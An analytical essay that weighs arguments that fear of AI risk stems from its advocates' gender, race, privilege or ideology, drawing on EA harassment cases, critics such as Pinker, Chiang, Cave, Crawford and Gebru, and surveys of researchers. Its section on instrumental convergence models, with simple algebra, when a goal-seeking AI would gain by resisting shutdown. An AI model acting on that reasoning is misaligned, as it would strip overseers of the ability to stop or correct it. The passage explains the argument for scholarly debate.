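In February 2023 *TIME* magazine published accounts from several women of sexual harassment at parties, lunches and other events with ties to effective altruism (EA). The movement overlaps with the rationalist community and supplies many recruits to AI safety. Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), by a journalist who belongs to the movement, pointed out that EA has no obvious hierarchy. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the community but has authority over only part of it, so nobody can dismiss a harasser from the movement the way an employer can dismiss one from a job.

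Later that month, *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans* (Low, Oak and Grabowski, 2023) announced a CEA project on how women and gender minorities fare in the movement. The team examined existing data, interviewed community members, and sent recommendations to EA organisations and groups. It kept its full findings in an internal document, so outsiders cannot use them to judge whether harassment drives women away.

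A trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, resigned after reports of sexual misconduct. According to *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*, people had already reported accusations to CEA's community health team. The boards hired a law firm to investigate the trustee's conduct and the team's response.

*CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026) is a former employee's account of a later case. After someone raped her in an incident unrelated to work, a colleague described the assault in a document and sent it to managers. At least 11 people at an organisation of about 50 eventually had access to it. She writes that managers took no protective action for about nine months. After an outside lawyer concluded that the colleague's conduct was harassment, CEA still expected her to work in the same office as the colleague, and she resigned. A second investigator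 found that it was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

The colleague has since left, and CEA reached a settlement that allows her to speak publicly. Robinson, CEA's chief executive, apologised for "real failures" and said that CEA had begun training but that its culture also needed to change.

In this case a woman left her job at an EA organisation because of harassment and the response to it. She stayed in the movement, though, and her job was organising events rather than AI safety research. *On sexism in the effective altruism community*, an essay apparently by the same woman, describes others who "bounce off" because they have nobody they trust to turn to. She doesn't consider EA particularly sexist, but she found many members quick to defend a man whose behaviour she had described. People who leave quietly after such conversations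 may never file a complaint or answer a later survey, so their number is hard to estimate.

### Who is dissatisfied with effective altruism

The clearest evidence of a difference between men and women comes from *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024), which reports a survey of 398 EA community members in December 2023 and January 2024. When asked what made them dissatisfied with the community, 304 answered in their own words. Of these, 19% named diversity and inclusion as a very important reason, and 16% named an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Only 3% named scandals involving harassment, and 13% named the collapse of FTX.

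Women and others who did not identify as men were more likely than men to mention diversity, the way EA chooses its causes, and the focus on AI and existential risk. Men more often mentioned scandals, leadership and poor reasoning. The researchers did not give the size of these differences, and any estimates can't be very precise because 16% of 304 people is only about 49.

This result somewhat supports the agenda claim, since it suggests that an EA movement with more women might spend a smaller share of its money on AI. It is weaker evidence for the correlation claim, because someone can believe that AI could kill everyone and still think that EA neglects global poverty.

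The low figure for harassment does not show that harassment has little effect. The question was open-ended, so people mentioned whatever came to mind, and people whom harassment had driven out were unlikely to answer. However, some respondents found the survey through a forum post that also advertised a survey on harassment, which may have attracted people particularly concerned about it.

Women in EA are also slightly less satisfied than men and slightly less likely to expect to stay. In the 2024 EA Survey, men rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.24 out of 10 on average, and everyone else rated it at 6.88. On a seven-point scale of how likely they were to be involved in three years, men averaged 5.58 and others 5.41. White and non-white respondents gave almost identical answers to both questions. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) also found that men were more satisfied,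 and 84% of all its respondents expected to stay.

In both surveys, people who gave higher priority to longtermist causes were more satisfied. If women are less enthusiastic about the focus on AI, and unenthusiastic people are more likely to leave, departures would make the movement more male and more concerned about AI. The views of the women who stayed would be closer to the men's than those of all the women who joined, so a survey of current members could understate how much the focus on AI puts women off.

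### Is the shortage of women in computer science enough?

A rival explanation is that AI safety is mostly male because computer science is. Women earn about 24% of American doctorates in computer science and made up 28% of the applicants who met the mentors' standard for MATS in summer 2026. The pool of candidates may therefore be enough to explain the gender imbalance among people entering the field.

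Departures alone probably don't explain why only about 10% of the established technical researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey were women. Suppose a group starts with 24% women, recruits nobody and loses 10% of its men every year. To reach 10% women after five years, it would have to lose 27% of its women every year. The EA data show no sign of such a large gap between women's and men's departure rates, and most of AE Studio's respondents were under 30, so few can have been in the field long. Narrow recruitment is a more likely cause, unless the low figure comes from the survey's reliance on LessWrong.

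Only about 26% of effective altruists are women. The supply of computer scientists can't explain this either, since fewer than one in five respondents to the EA Survey pursue research of any kind. It is an even weaker explanation for why so few effective altruists live in China, where many AI researchers train. English-language forums, campus groups and personal contacts explain that better.

If the recruitment pool fully explained the gender gap, women would apply in proportion to their share of the pool, pass selection as often as men and stay in the field as long. In MATS's records, women's share of applicants with a known gender has risen and women have passed selection almost as often as men, which is some evidence on the first two points. Training programmes could provide the missing evidence on how long people stay by checking every few years which former participants still work on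 AI safety, and comparing them with people of the same age and training in other AI jobs.

Such a study would have to combine several rounds. One MATS round has about 120 fellows, perhaps 34 of them women. If 80% of the men and 70% of the women were still in the field three years later, the gap would be only three or four women, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 former fellows, including 280 women, the same gap would be about 28 women and very unlikely to be due to chance.

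If safety organisations employ few women mainly because few women train in computer science, the share of women should be much higher in policy, communications and operations, which do not require that training, than in technical research. If those jobs are just as male as the technical ones, the cause is more likely to be recruitment through personal networks or the way organisations treat women.

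## Essays and cultural histories: the claim that fear of AI reflects its authors

Some of the most influential criticism of AI safety appears in essays and cultural histories that attribute the fear of AI to the circumstances of the people who feel it. They make two main arguments. The projection argument is that people who are used to dominating others imagine an intelligent machine that will dominate them. The privilege argument is that people unharmed by current AI are free to worry about future AI.

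Both arguments have some initial appeal. An executive who has driven every smaller competitor out of business may believe that something smarter would do the same to him. A defendant whose sentence depends on a faulty risk score has a more urgent problem than superintelligence.

### Alpha males and ruthless companies

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, gave a well-known version of the projection argument. AI dystopias, he wrote, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from elsewhere. In his view, despots want power because natural selection shaped human brains, and no such process shapes an AI system. He found it telling that many "techno-prophets" never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve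 problems but with no desire to kill or dominate.

Most of Pinker's 2015 essay objects to the idea that anything intelligent must want power, and the objection applies to anyone who believes that. His remark about techno-prophets, however, hints at an explanation for why certain people are afraid. He doesn't quote any of them or compare men's and women's fears to support it. In 2026 he told Alexander that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction defends most of the essay but not this remark.

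Pinker also expected engineers to build in safeguards, as they do for table saws. He thought they would have plenty of time because AI was progressing so slowly, but it has since progressed faster than he expected.

Later writers have developed the evolutionary argument. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* suggests that people project their own "Darwinian demons" onto machines. *Does AI Dream of Domination?* (2025) adds that a system spread across countless servers has no single body to protect, and that one that can copy itself endlessly would have no evolutionary reason to feel fear.

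The science fiction writer Ted Chiang attributes fear of AI to capitalism rather than male psychology. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this plausible because they are used to companies that behave the same way, such as start-ups that try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

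Chiang argues that the strawberry machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea. The people who run companies have this ability, but markets do not reward them for using it. He concludes that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

Chiang's evidence is that the AI people fear resembles ruthless technology companies, and that a few billionaires are afraid of AI. One of his own examples counts against him. He rejects the theory that the warnings are a deliberate distraction, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would benefit from a distraction, was complacent about AI. But Zuckerberg's company once had the motto "Move fast and break things". If ruthless business habits produced the fear, he should have been among the most frightened people in the industry.

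In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander argued that the resemblance between companies and dangerous AI does not show that such AI is impossible. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. Companies and dangerous AI may resemble each other because both pursue targets, such as market share or a strawberry harvest, that leave out much of what people care about. If so, Chiang's companies are evidence that a system can do great harm without malice, which is what people worried about AI believe.

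Chiang's better argument does not depend on projection. He thinks people prefer designing "friendly" AI to regulating companies because it is more fun, much as planning for a zombie apocalypse is more fun than reducing global warming. This is a version of the agenda claim, and someone who takes the strawberry machine scenario seriously could agree with it.

### Why a machine might resist without wanting power

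The main reply to the projection argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful. This idea does not assume that the systems want to dominate anyone. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it.

A capable system might compare possible plans and choose the one it expects to produce the most strawberries. It would produce none if people switched it off, and fewer if they changed its goal to growing blueberries, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire money, land and computing power, which are useful for growing strawberries, as they are for almost anything else. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) adds self-improvement, since a more capable system would reach its goal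 better. People can interfere with all these plans, and they use land and energy themselves. If the system can overcome them, and its goal gives no weight to their interests, the highest-scoring plan may be one that removes them.

A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let *p* be the system's chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running, *q* its chance if people switch it off, and *s* the chance that they will try. If the system lets them, its overall chance of success is

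(1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*.

If it prevents them, at a cost of *c* in lost chance of success, its overall chance is *p* − *c*. Preventing them is therefore the better plan whenever

*s*(*p* − *q*) > *c*.

A system can do better by resisting shutdown even if it has no fear, pride or testosterone. Suppose it has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and people are 25% likely to try to switch it off. It then does better by resisting, as long as resistance reduces the 90% chance by less than 20 percentage points.

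Pinker's own premise supports part of this argument. If goals are separate from intelligence, a brilliant machine need not want to rule the world, but nor must it care about people. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an online discussion of one of Pinker's debates, commenters complain that he criticizes a supposed "alpha-male lust for domination" without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence.

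He has, however, answered a related example, a machine that turns everything into paperclips. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his view that a system pursuing one goal while ignoring all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and put it in charge. This is a fair objection to the simplest examples. But a system with a hundred goals would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, unless one of those goals was to respect people's decision to do so. Its makers might put it in charge because they hadn't noticed that this goal was missing.

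A similar argument draws on what the AI researcher Stuart Russell calls the "gorilla problem". *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella 2024) explains that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line around ten million years ago. Gorillas are stronger than people but now depend on them for survival. Human Progress replies that natural selection made both species but does not make AI. That is true, but farmers who clear a forest because they want the land can harm gorillas without any urge to dominate them.

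*Does AI Dream of Domination?* comes close to conceding the point. It argues that an AI facing a superior opponent would estimate its chance of success and its likely losses, then fight or withdraw, as a chess player calmly sacrifices a pawn. It calls this "strategy, not fear", but instrumental convergence requires only strategy.

But the argument applies only to a system that pursues goals over long periods, understands that people can switch it off and has some way to stop them. A system that gave great weight to its users' wishes would have a strong reason not to resist, so *c* would be large and it would allow the switch-off. The insight Chiang demands could have the same effect if it means that a machine cares whether its makers would approve, but not if the machine only understands that they would disapprove.

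Critics can therefore accept the logic but deny that AI systems are like this. In 2017, according to Undark, many sceptics pointed out that existing AI worked only on specific tasks, such as driving or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. That objection is much weaker now that a single general-purpose model can do many kinds of work. Researchers can find out how closely such models fit the description by experimenting on them, but not by studying the personalities of the people who built them.

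### Intelligence as a licence to rule

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, offers a historical version of the projection argument. He argues that people in the West have long used claims about intelligence to decide who may rule whom. *Intelligence* (Cave, 2017) begins with Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings, and Aristotle, who held that people with more reason should naturally rule over women, slaves and animals. European colonizers later used the same reasoning to justify taking land from peoples they considered less intelligent.

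*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) continues the history into modern testing. Francis Galton, who coined "eugenics" for the attempt to improve human stock through breeding, also made the first systematic attempt to measure mental ability. During the First World War, American psychologists with ties to the eugenics movement tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank "Nordic" people above all others. Brigham went on to create the SAT, the American university entrance test, and later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless.

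Cave argues that people raised to believe the cleverest should rule see a machine cleverer than any human as a new master. In his view, affluent white men have the most to lose, because a claim to superior intelligence has justified their position for centuries. They must either give up their position to the machines or abandon the belief that justified it. Cave suggests that people outside this elite "might be less concerned", because others who claim to be superior already oppress them.

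Powerful people repeatedly used intelligence to justify domination, and this history is well documented. Its link to present-day fear of AI is a hypothesis, and Cave offers no interviews or surveys of people who have that fear. There is also a long gap in the idea's influence. In 2017 Cave described it as a "red thread" through Western thought, but in the 2020 paper Cave wrote that it was far from predominant for most of the two thousand years after Aristotle, when piety and inherited right counted for more.

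Cave tries to explain both why the West as a whole has enjoyed stories about machine uprisings, from the 1921 play *R.U.R.* to the *Terminator* films, and why the loudest warnings come from an elite. A belief that everyone in a culture absorbs can help explain the first but not the second, so Cave adds that the elite has more to lose.

Cave predicts that people outside the elite will worry less about AI. The opposite prediction would have been just as natural, since people whose ancestors lost their land to invaders with better technology have good reason to fear a more capable newcomer. If critics are willing to explain either result, a survey cannot test the theory. To his credit, Cave commits to one prediction, so comparing the opinions of different groups can provide evidence for or against his claim.

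Cave's strongest statistical evidence is about recruitment. He cites an American study by Leslie and colleagues, who found that academic fields whose members prize "brilliance", including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. This may help explain why so many AI researchers are men, which supports the claim about the field's composition, but the finding would hold whether or not AI is dangerous.

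### Science fiction and patriarchy

Stories may also influence the people who build AI. In *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Cave says that many leading figures in the field openly admit that science fiction shaped them as children.

Katrine Kielos-Marçal builds her argument on this influence. She writes that no technology has been so richly imagined before its launch, and asks "whose plots are these?" As an example, she cites a November 2023 conversation between Musk and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Musk mentioned his fear of killer robots, and Sunak was relieved that the monsters in the films he had seen had an off-switch. Kielos-Marçal compares deadly AI to the monsters of earlier societies, which she thinks show what people were really anxious about. She also objects that the fear makes technology look unstoppable, so that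 people try to predict it or adapt to it instead of deciding how it should develop.

Many films lend themselves to a reading based on gender. According to *Female Robots in Flux* (2024), the critic Andreas Huyssen interpreted the robot Maria in *Metropolis* (1927) as an expression of men's fear of both women and technology. DAME's *Even AI Robots Don’t Want to Submit to the Patriarchy* (2025) places the horror film *M3GAN 2.0* in more than a century of stories that connect female robots with servitude and rebellion. Katherine Cross sees powerful men's anxieties in *Her* and *Ex Machina*, in which artificial women abandon or attack the men they were supposed to please. These films, at least, do share a pattern in which a man acquires a perfectly obedient woman and the horror begins when she wants something else.

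Other critics find different anxieties in the same fear.

| Writer or outlet | What the fear of AI expresses |
|---|---|
| Kielos-Marçal | Patriarchy's fear of itself |
| Chiang | Unchecked capitalism |
| Cave | The belief that the most intelligent should rule |
| Malik | Fear of democracy |
| e-flux | Misplaced class anxiety and misogynistic fantasy |
| Spiked | Hatred of mankind |

*Fear of democracy as fear of technology* (Malik, 2024) compares today's worries about AI with those of H. G. Wells. Wells feared new weapons, but he also thought the "common man" was a violent fool and imagined an unelected world government. e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* argues that stories of machine rebellion ignore the economics of automation. Spiked's *The robots are not taking over* (2014) responds to Stephen Hawking's warnings by arguing that computers will never form ethical or political judgments.

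More than one of these interpretations could be true, but the stories alone can't show which explains why a particular person worries. Evidence on points where their predictions differ would help. If patriarchy is the source of the fear, men should worry more than women. If capitalism is the source, entrepreneurs should worry more than civil servants, whatever their gender.

The robots in these films also have little in common with the systems in the argument from instrumental convergence, which need no body, gender or resentment. A viewer's fear of *Ex Machina* may well be a fear of women, but that would not explain why a computer scientist worries that a program has a reason to avoid being switched off. The evidence for a link would be stronger if critics could show that researchers who grew up watching such films worry more about AI than colleagues who did not.

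The argument from masculinity has become familiar enough to attract parody. *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, a hoax paper that Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote under a false name, argues that straight white men fear AI will subordinate them as they have subordinated others. The hoax was a test of academic journals' standards, so it is not evidence against the arguments of Kielos-Marçal or Cave.

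### Worry as a privilege

Kate Crawford, one of the three researchers behind *Discriminating Systems*, published the best-known statement of the privilege argument in the New York Times in 2016, under the title *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She named Musk and Bostrom as prominent voices warning of an existential threat. In her central passage, quoted by Boing Boing, she described the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence as "affluent white men" and suggested that, for them, the biggest threat may be an artificially intelligent "apex predator". For people who already face marginalization or bias, she wrote, "the threats are here".

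Crawford's evidence is mainly harms that had already happened. Face recognition works less well on nonwhite faces when developers train it mostly on white ones. The news organization ProPublica had investigated software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The New York Times (2016) reported that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high-risk, and white defendants were twice as likely to be wrongly labeled low-risk.

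These findings establish that AI was harming people whom the public debate neglected, but they don't show how likely a future catastrophe is or why Musk and Bostrom worried. The phrase "loudest voices" also describes who gets heard. Newspapers quote rich and famous men on most subjects, so their prominence in this debate is weak evidence that other people were unconcerned.

The argument is more plausible as an explanation of what people pay attention to. A tenant with water coming through the ceiling has little time to think about whether the foundations are sinking, while a neighbour with a dry flat may think about nothing else. The tenant can reasonably ask the landlord to fix the roof first. But the foundations may still be sinking, and if they are, the tenant will lose their home too.

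Privilege also doesn't explain why comfortable people would worry about AI in particular, rather than asteroids, pandemics or old age. Critics therefore often combine it with projection, as Crawford does with her apex predator. Another essay, DAME (2023), criticizes endless rumination on future threats from robots that learned from men "who fancied themselves kings and captains of industry", and advocates developing "decolonized" AI instead.

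Someone can make the privilege argument and still accept that the danger exists. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Falk calls the fear of superhuman AI "Frankenstein Syndrome" and considers it a possible distraction, but grants that superintelligence is "certainly a possibility". Experiments can test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

### White robots

If AI looks white in pictures and films, people may imagine its dangers and benefits mainly from a white point of view. Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, make this argument using four kinds of evidence: humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock images, and film and television. (They write "White" for ethnicity and "white" for colour.)

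They also draw on experiments by other researchers, which show that people see race in machines and transfer some of their prejudices to them. In one, Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of a robot to match the skin of Black and white people and asked participants to identify its race. Between 53% and 70% gave the race that matched the colouring, while 7% to 20% chose the option "does not apply". In another, Strait and colleagues collected online comments on videos of three androids. The Black and East Asian androids received over twice as many dehumanizing comments as the white one.

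The evidence that AI in general is depicted as white is less systematic. Cave and Dihal's evidence on stock images comes from two Google searches in April 2020. In the top results for "artificial intelligence", they found two pictures with human hands and two with humanoid robots that they could classify by race, and considered all four white. A search for "artificial intelligence robot" gave a clearer majority of white figures, but many were made of white plastic, which designers may choose for reasons unrelated to race, as they do for refrigerators.

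Their well-known film examples include the Terminator, RoboCop, the replicants of *Blade Runner*, Sonny in *I, Robot*, Ava in *Ex Machina*, Maria in *Metropolis*, HAL in *2001* and Samantha in *Her*. White actors played or voiced all of them. But white actors have played most leading roles in Western films. If they had played 90% of them, eight roles picked at random would all have white actors 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

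Cave and Dihal anticipate this objection and reply that film-makers have often given aliens, such as Ming in *Flash Gordon* and Jar Jar Binks in *Star Wars*, the features of non-white stereotypes, so white robots must reflect a choice. They attribute that choice to an old association of intelligence, professional work and power with white people. They argue that when white audiences imagine superior beings overtaking them, they can only picture superior versions of themselves, like Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator. This is a racial form of the projection argument. Counting white and non-white robots and aliens in a random sample of films would test it better than listing famous examples.

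The philosopher Shelley Park (2021) wanted a more detailed account, and argued in *More than Skin Deep* that whiteness takes many forms in AI and combines with gender and other traits. In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal (2021) agreed that portrayals vary, and that film-makers often use AI characters to explore themes unrelated to technology, such as motherhood or mortality. But they maintained that a common mythology links AI with inventiveness, power and generality, which Western culture has treated as the attributes of white men. Their concession about unrelated themes limits what we can learn from films about fear of AI, because a robot in a story about motherhood may have little to do with anyone's view of computers.

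A more hostile reply, Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021), argued that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, not white oppression. This doesn't address Cave and Dihal's argument, which was about how people picture AI. They did not claim that the fear of losing control of it is baseless. At most, they suggest that such pictures "could" focus the debate on the opportunities and risks for white middle-class men, and they call for further investigation.

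### The TESCREAL bundle

In a 2024 paper, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They criticize the ideas behind this aim by tracing them to Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

"TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping movements and beliefs. Transhumanists favour using technology to enhance human beings. Extropians and cosmists, whose views are nearly the same, look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space. Singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The acronym also covers rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

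The historical link is transhumanism. Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, traces the word to 1957 and to the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. Proponents of the first tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, while proponents of the second hope to alter or enhance people with technology. Gebru and Torres see the quest for AGI as a continuation of the second wave.

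This kind of evidence can show that people borrowed ideas from one another and shared certain hopes. It is much less useful for explaining fear of AI, because the bundle includes people who draw opposite conclusions. Gebru and Torres place both Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in it. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone and wants to halt research on it indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delaying it will cause deaths. Something other than a shared intellectual background must therefore explain why a particular person is afraid.

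Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes the most detailed objection. Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, for example that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But people who share one of these beliefs often reject others. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance human beings or settle space. Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten humanity within 30 years.

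Gebru and Torres answer part of this. Their paper, as Globaia notes, is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI. They acknowledge that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds every view, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. This makes the historical claim easier to defend but less relevant to ordinary safety researchers, whose reasons for worrying about AI may include none of the seven beliefs.

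Brennan does not dispute the connection with eugenics, but it is unclear how much the connection matters, because people can use an idea for purposes its inventor did not have. For example, Galton also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms. A more direct test of the agenda claim would be to check whether funders who hope to settle the galaxy choose different safety projects from funders who want to protect people alive today.

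Torres's views also show that people can fear advanced technology without holding these beliefs. Torres is a former longtermist who now considers the ideology dangerous and is one of the movement's harshest critics, but still shares its fear of catastrophe. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres writes that if technology keeps advancing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if". Torres wants AI research to stop, as Yudkowsky does, and supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one.

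### Earlier warnings and other advocates

The fear of losing control of intelligent machines is also older than most of the groups that critics hold responsible. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described much of the modern problem of giving AI the right goals. He warned that if we give a machine a purpose and cannot easily interfere with it afterwards, we had better be sure the purpose is the one we really want.

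Turing and Wiener could not have taken the idea from effective altruism, longtermism or the companies Chiang writes about, such as Facebook and Uber, because none of these existed yet. Their warnings are therefore strong evidence against any theory that the fear of AI began with those groups. Chiang could answer that he is explaining why the fear became popular among technologists in the 2010s, and Gebru and Torres could answer that they are explaining its influence on companies and funders. The earlier warnings do not refute these narrower claims.

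Turing and Wiener are weaker evidence against Cave and Kielos-Marçal. Both were white, highly educated and celebrated for their intelligence, and Turing referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which people destroy their machines for fear of being overtaken. Critics can reasonably say that the fear came from fiction even then. But a taste for domination is unlikely to explain either man's fear. The British state prosecuted Turing for homosexuality in 1952, and Wiener refused to work on weapons after the Second World War.

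A theory about affluent white men also fails to cover some present-day advocates. The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao takes part in international meetings on extreme AI risks, and Susan Rice and Mary Robinson signed the 2025 appeal for a ban on superintelligence. Critics could reply that Western films and English-language research have spread the fear around the world. That is possible, but the psychology of affluent white men would then not explain why people outside that group hold the fear.

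Critics can also adopt Crawford's narrower wording and claim to explain only the loudest voices. Exceptions such as Yao then don't count against the theory, since it no longer covers everyone who is worried. But fame, money and access to journalists may be enough to explain who is loudest, without projection. To show that projection is part of the explanation, critics would have to find that, among equally prominent people, those who want power more are more afraid of AI.

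## Surveys of AI researchers and effective altruists: who is worried

If fear of AI comes from the outlook of white Western men, male AI researchers should worry more than their female colleagues, and researchers educated in the West more than those educated in Asia. Surveys of people who know the field can only partly test these predictions, because those that asked about extinction provide little information about gender, and the best comparison of men and women is about AI's effects in general.

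### AI authors in 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of them answered, 15% of those with a working address. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

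Another group, chosen at random, gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The higher figure suggests that the wording influenced the answers.

The published results compare researchers by region, workplace and how much they had thought about the subject, but not by gender or race. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5%. Researchers with a first degree from Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those with one from North America or Europe. Critics who see the worry as peculiarly Western would expect the opposite.

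The gap may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If slightly more than half of one group say 5% or less, and slightly less than half of another do, the medians can be 5% and 10%. But even equal medians would count against the theory that Western researchers are more worried.

Asian-educated researchers were also more hopeful. Their median probability of an extremely good long-run outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task was 15%, compared with 10% among North Americans. They also expected such AI 11 years sooner than everyone else did, which is a reason for both more hope and more fear.

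### How far to trust the percentages

Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey. Of those who responded, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If researchers this worried were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, their true share would be about 23%. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to reduce this bias, and they found no sign that it was large enough to change the results much.

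Self-selection can have a large effect when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked almost the same question of the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times the mean among AI researchers. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, though the wording was slightly different and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers were surveyed.

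Some sceptics chose not to take the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thinks that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. The graduates gave much lower estimates if they had seen the odds of other unlikely events.

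The 5% is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, because all the groups answered the same questions. They are distorted only if the biases differ between groups, for example if worried Asian researchers were especially likely to respond.

### What newer surveys add

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the estimates of 241 language models with those of AI researchers, but still used figures from 2023 for the researchers.

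Those answers may no longer hold, because researchers' expectations can shift quickly. In the 2022 survey, they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060; a year later, the date was 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both years, but it may have risen or fallen since.

Surveys from 2025 provide newer evidence, but they don't show which groups fear extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The members disagreed widely about the details. A quarter of them thought AI had an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famously hard problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30%.

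In another recent survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most about AI. This is compatible with the earlier result, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

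### Men and women among the experts

Many surveys of AI researchers include too few women for a useful comparison with men. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 91% of respondents were men. A question about the long-run impact of AI drew 373 answers, so perhaps 34 came from women. A percentage based on 34 people has a margin of error of about 17 points.

The Pew Research Center reached more women. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports its survey of 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at any of 21 AI conferences. About 210 of them (21%) were women, and they were much less enthusiastic about AI than the men.

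| Experts' answers, 2024 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 63% | 36% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over 20 years | 12% | 23% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 11% | 24% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 81% | 64% |
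| Will one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 30% |

The 27-point gap in the first row is far too large to be due to chance. But only 12% of the people on Pew's list took part, and Pew could not weight the answers because nobody knows the makeup of the field. Women who dislike AI's direction may have been especially keen to respond.

Men and women may also do different kinds of work. Pew's list covered technical conferences such as NeurIPS, business events, and meetings on ethics and fairness. Suppose 70% of technical researchers and 20% of people who study AI's social effects expected a positive impact, regardless of gender. To produce Pew's result, 68% of the women and only 14% of the men would have to study social effects. Such an extreme division is unlikely, so differences in work probably explain only part of the gap.

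Women were much more concerned than men about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information, but men and women were roughly equally concerned about job losses and about people using AI to impersonate others.

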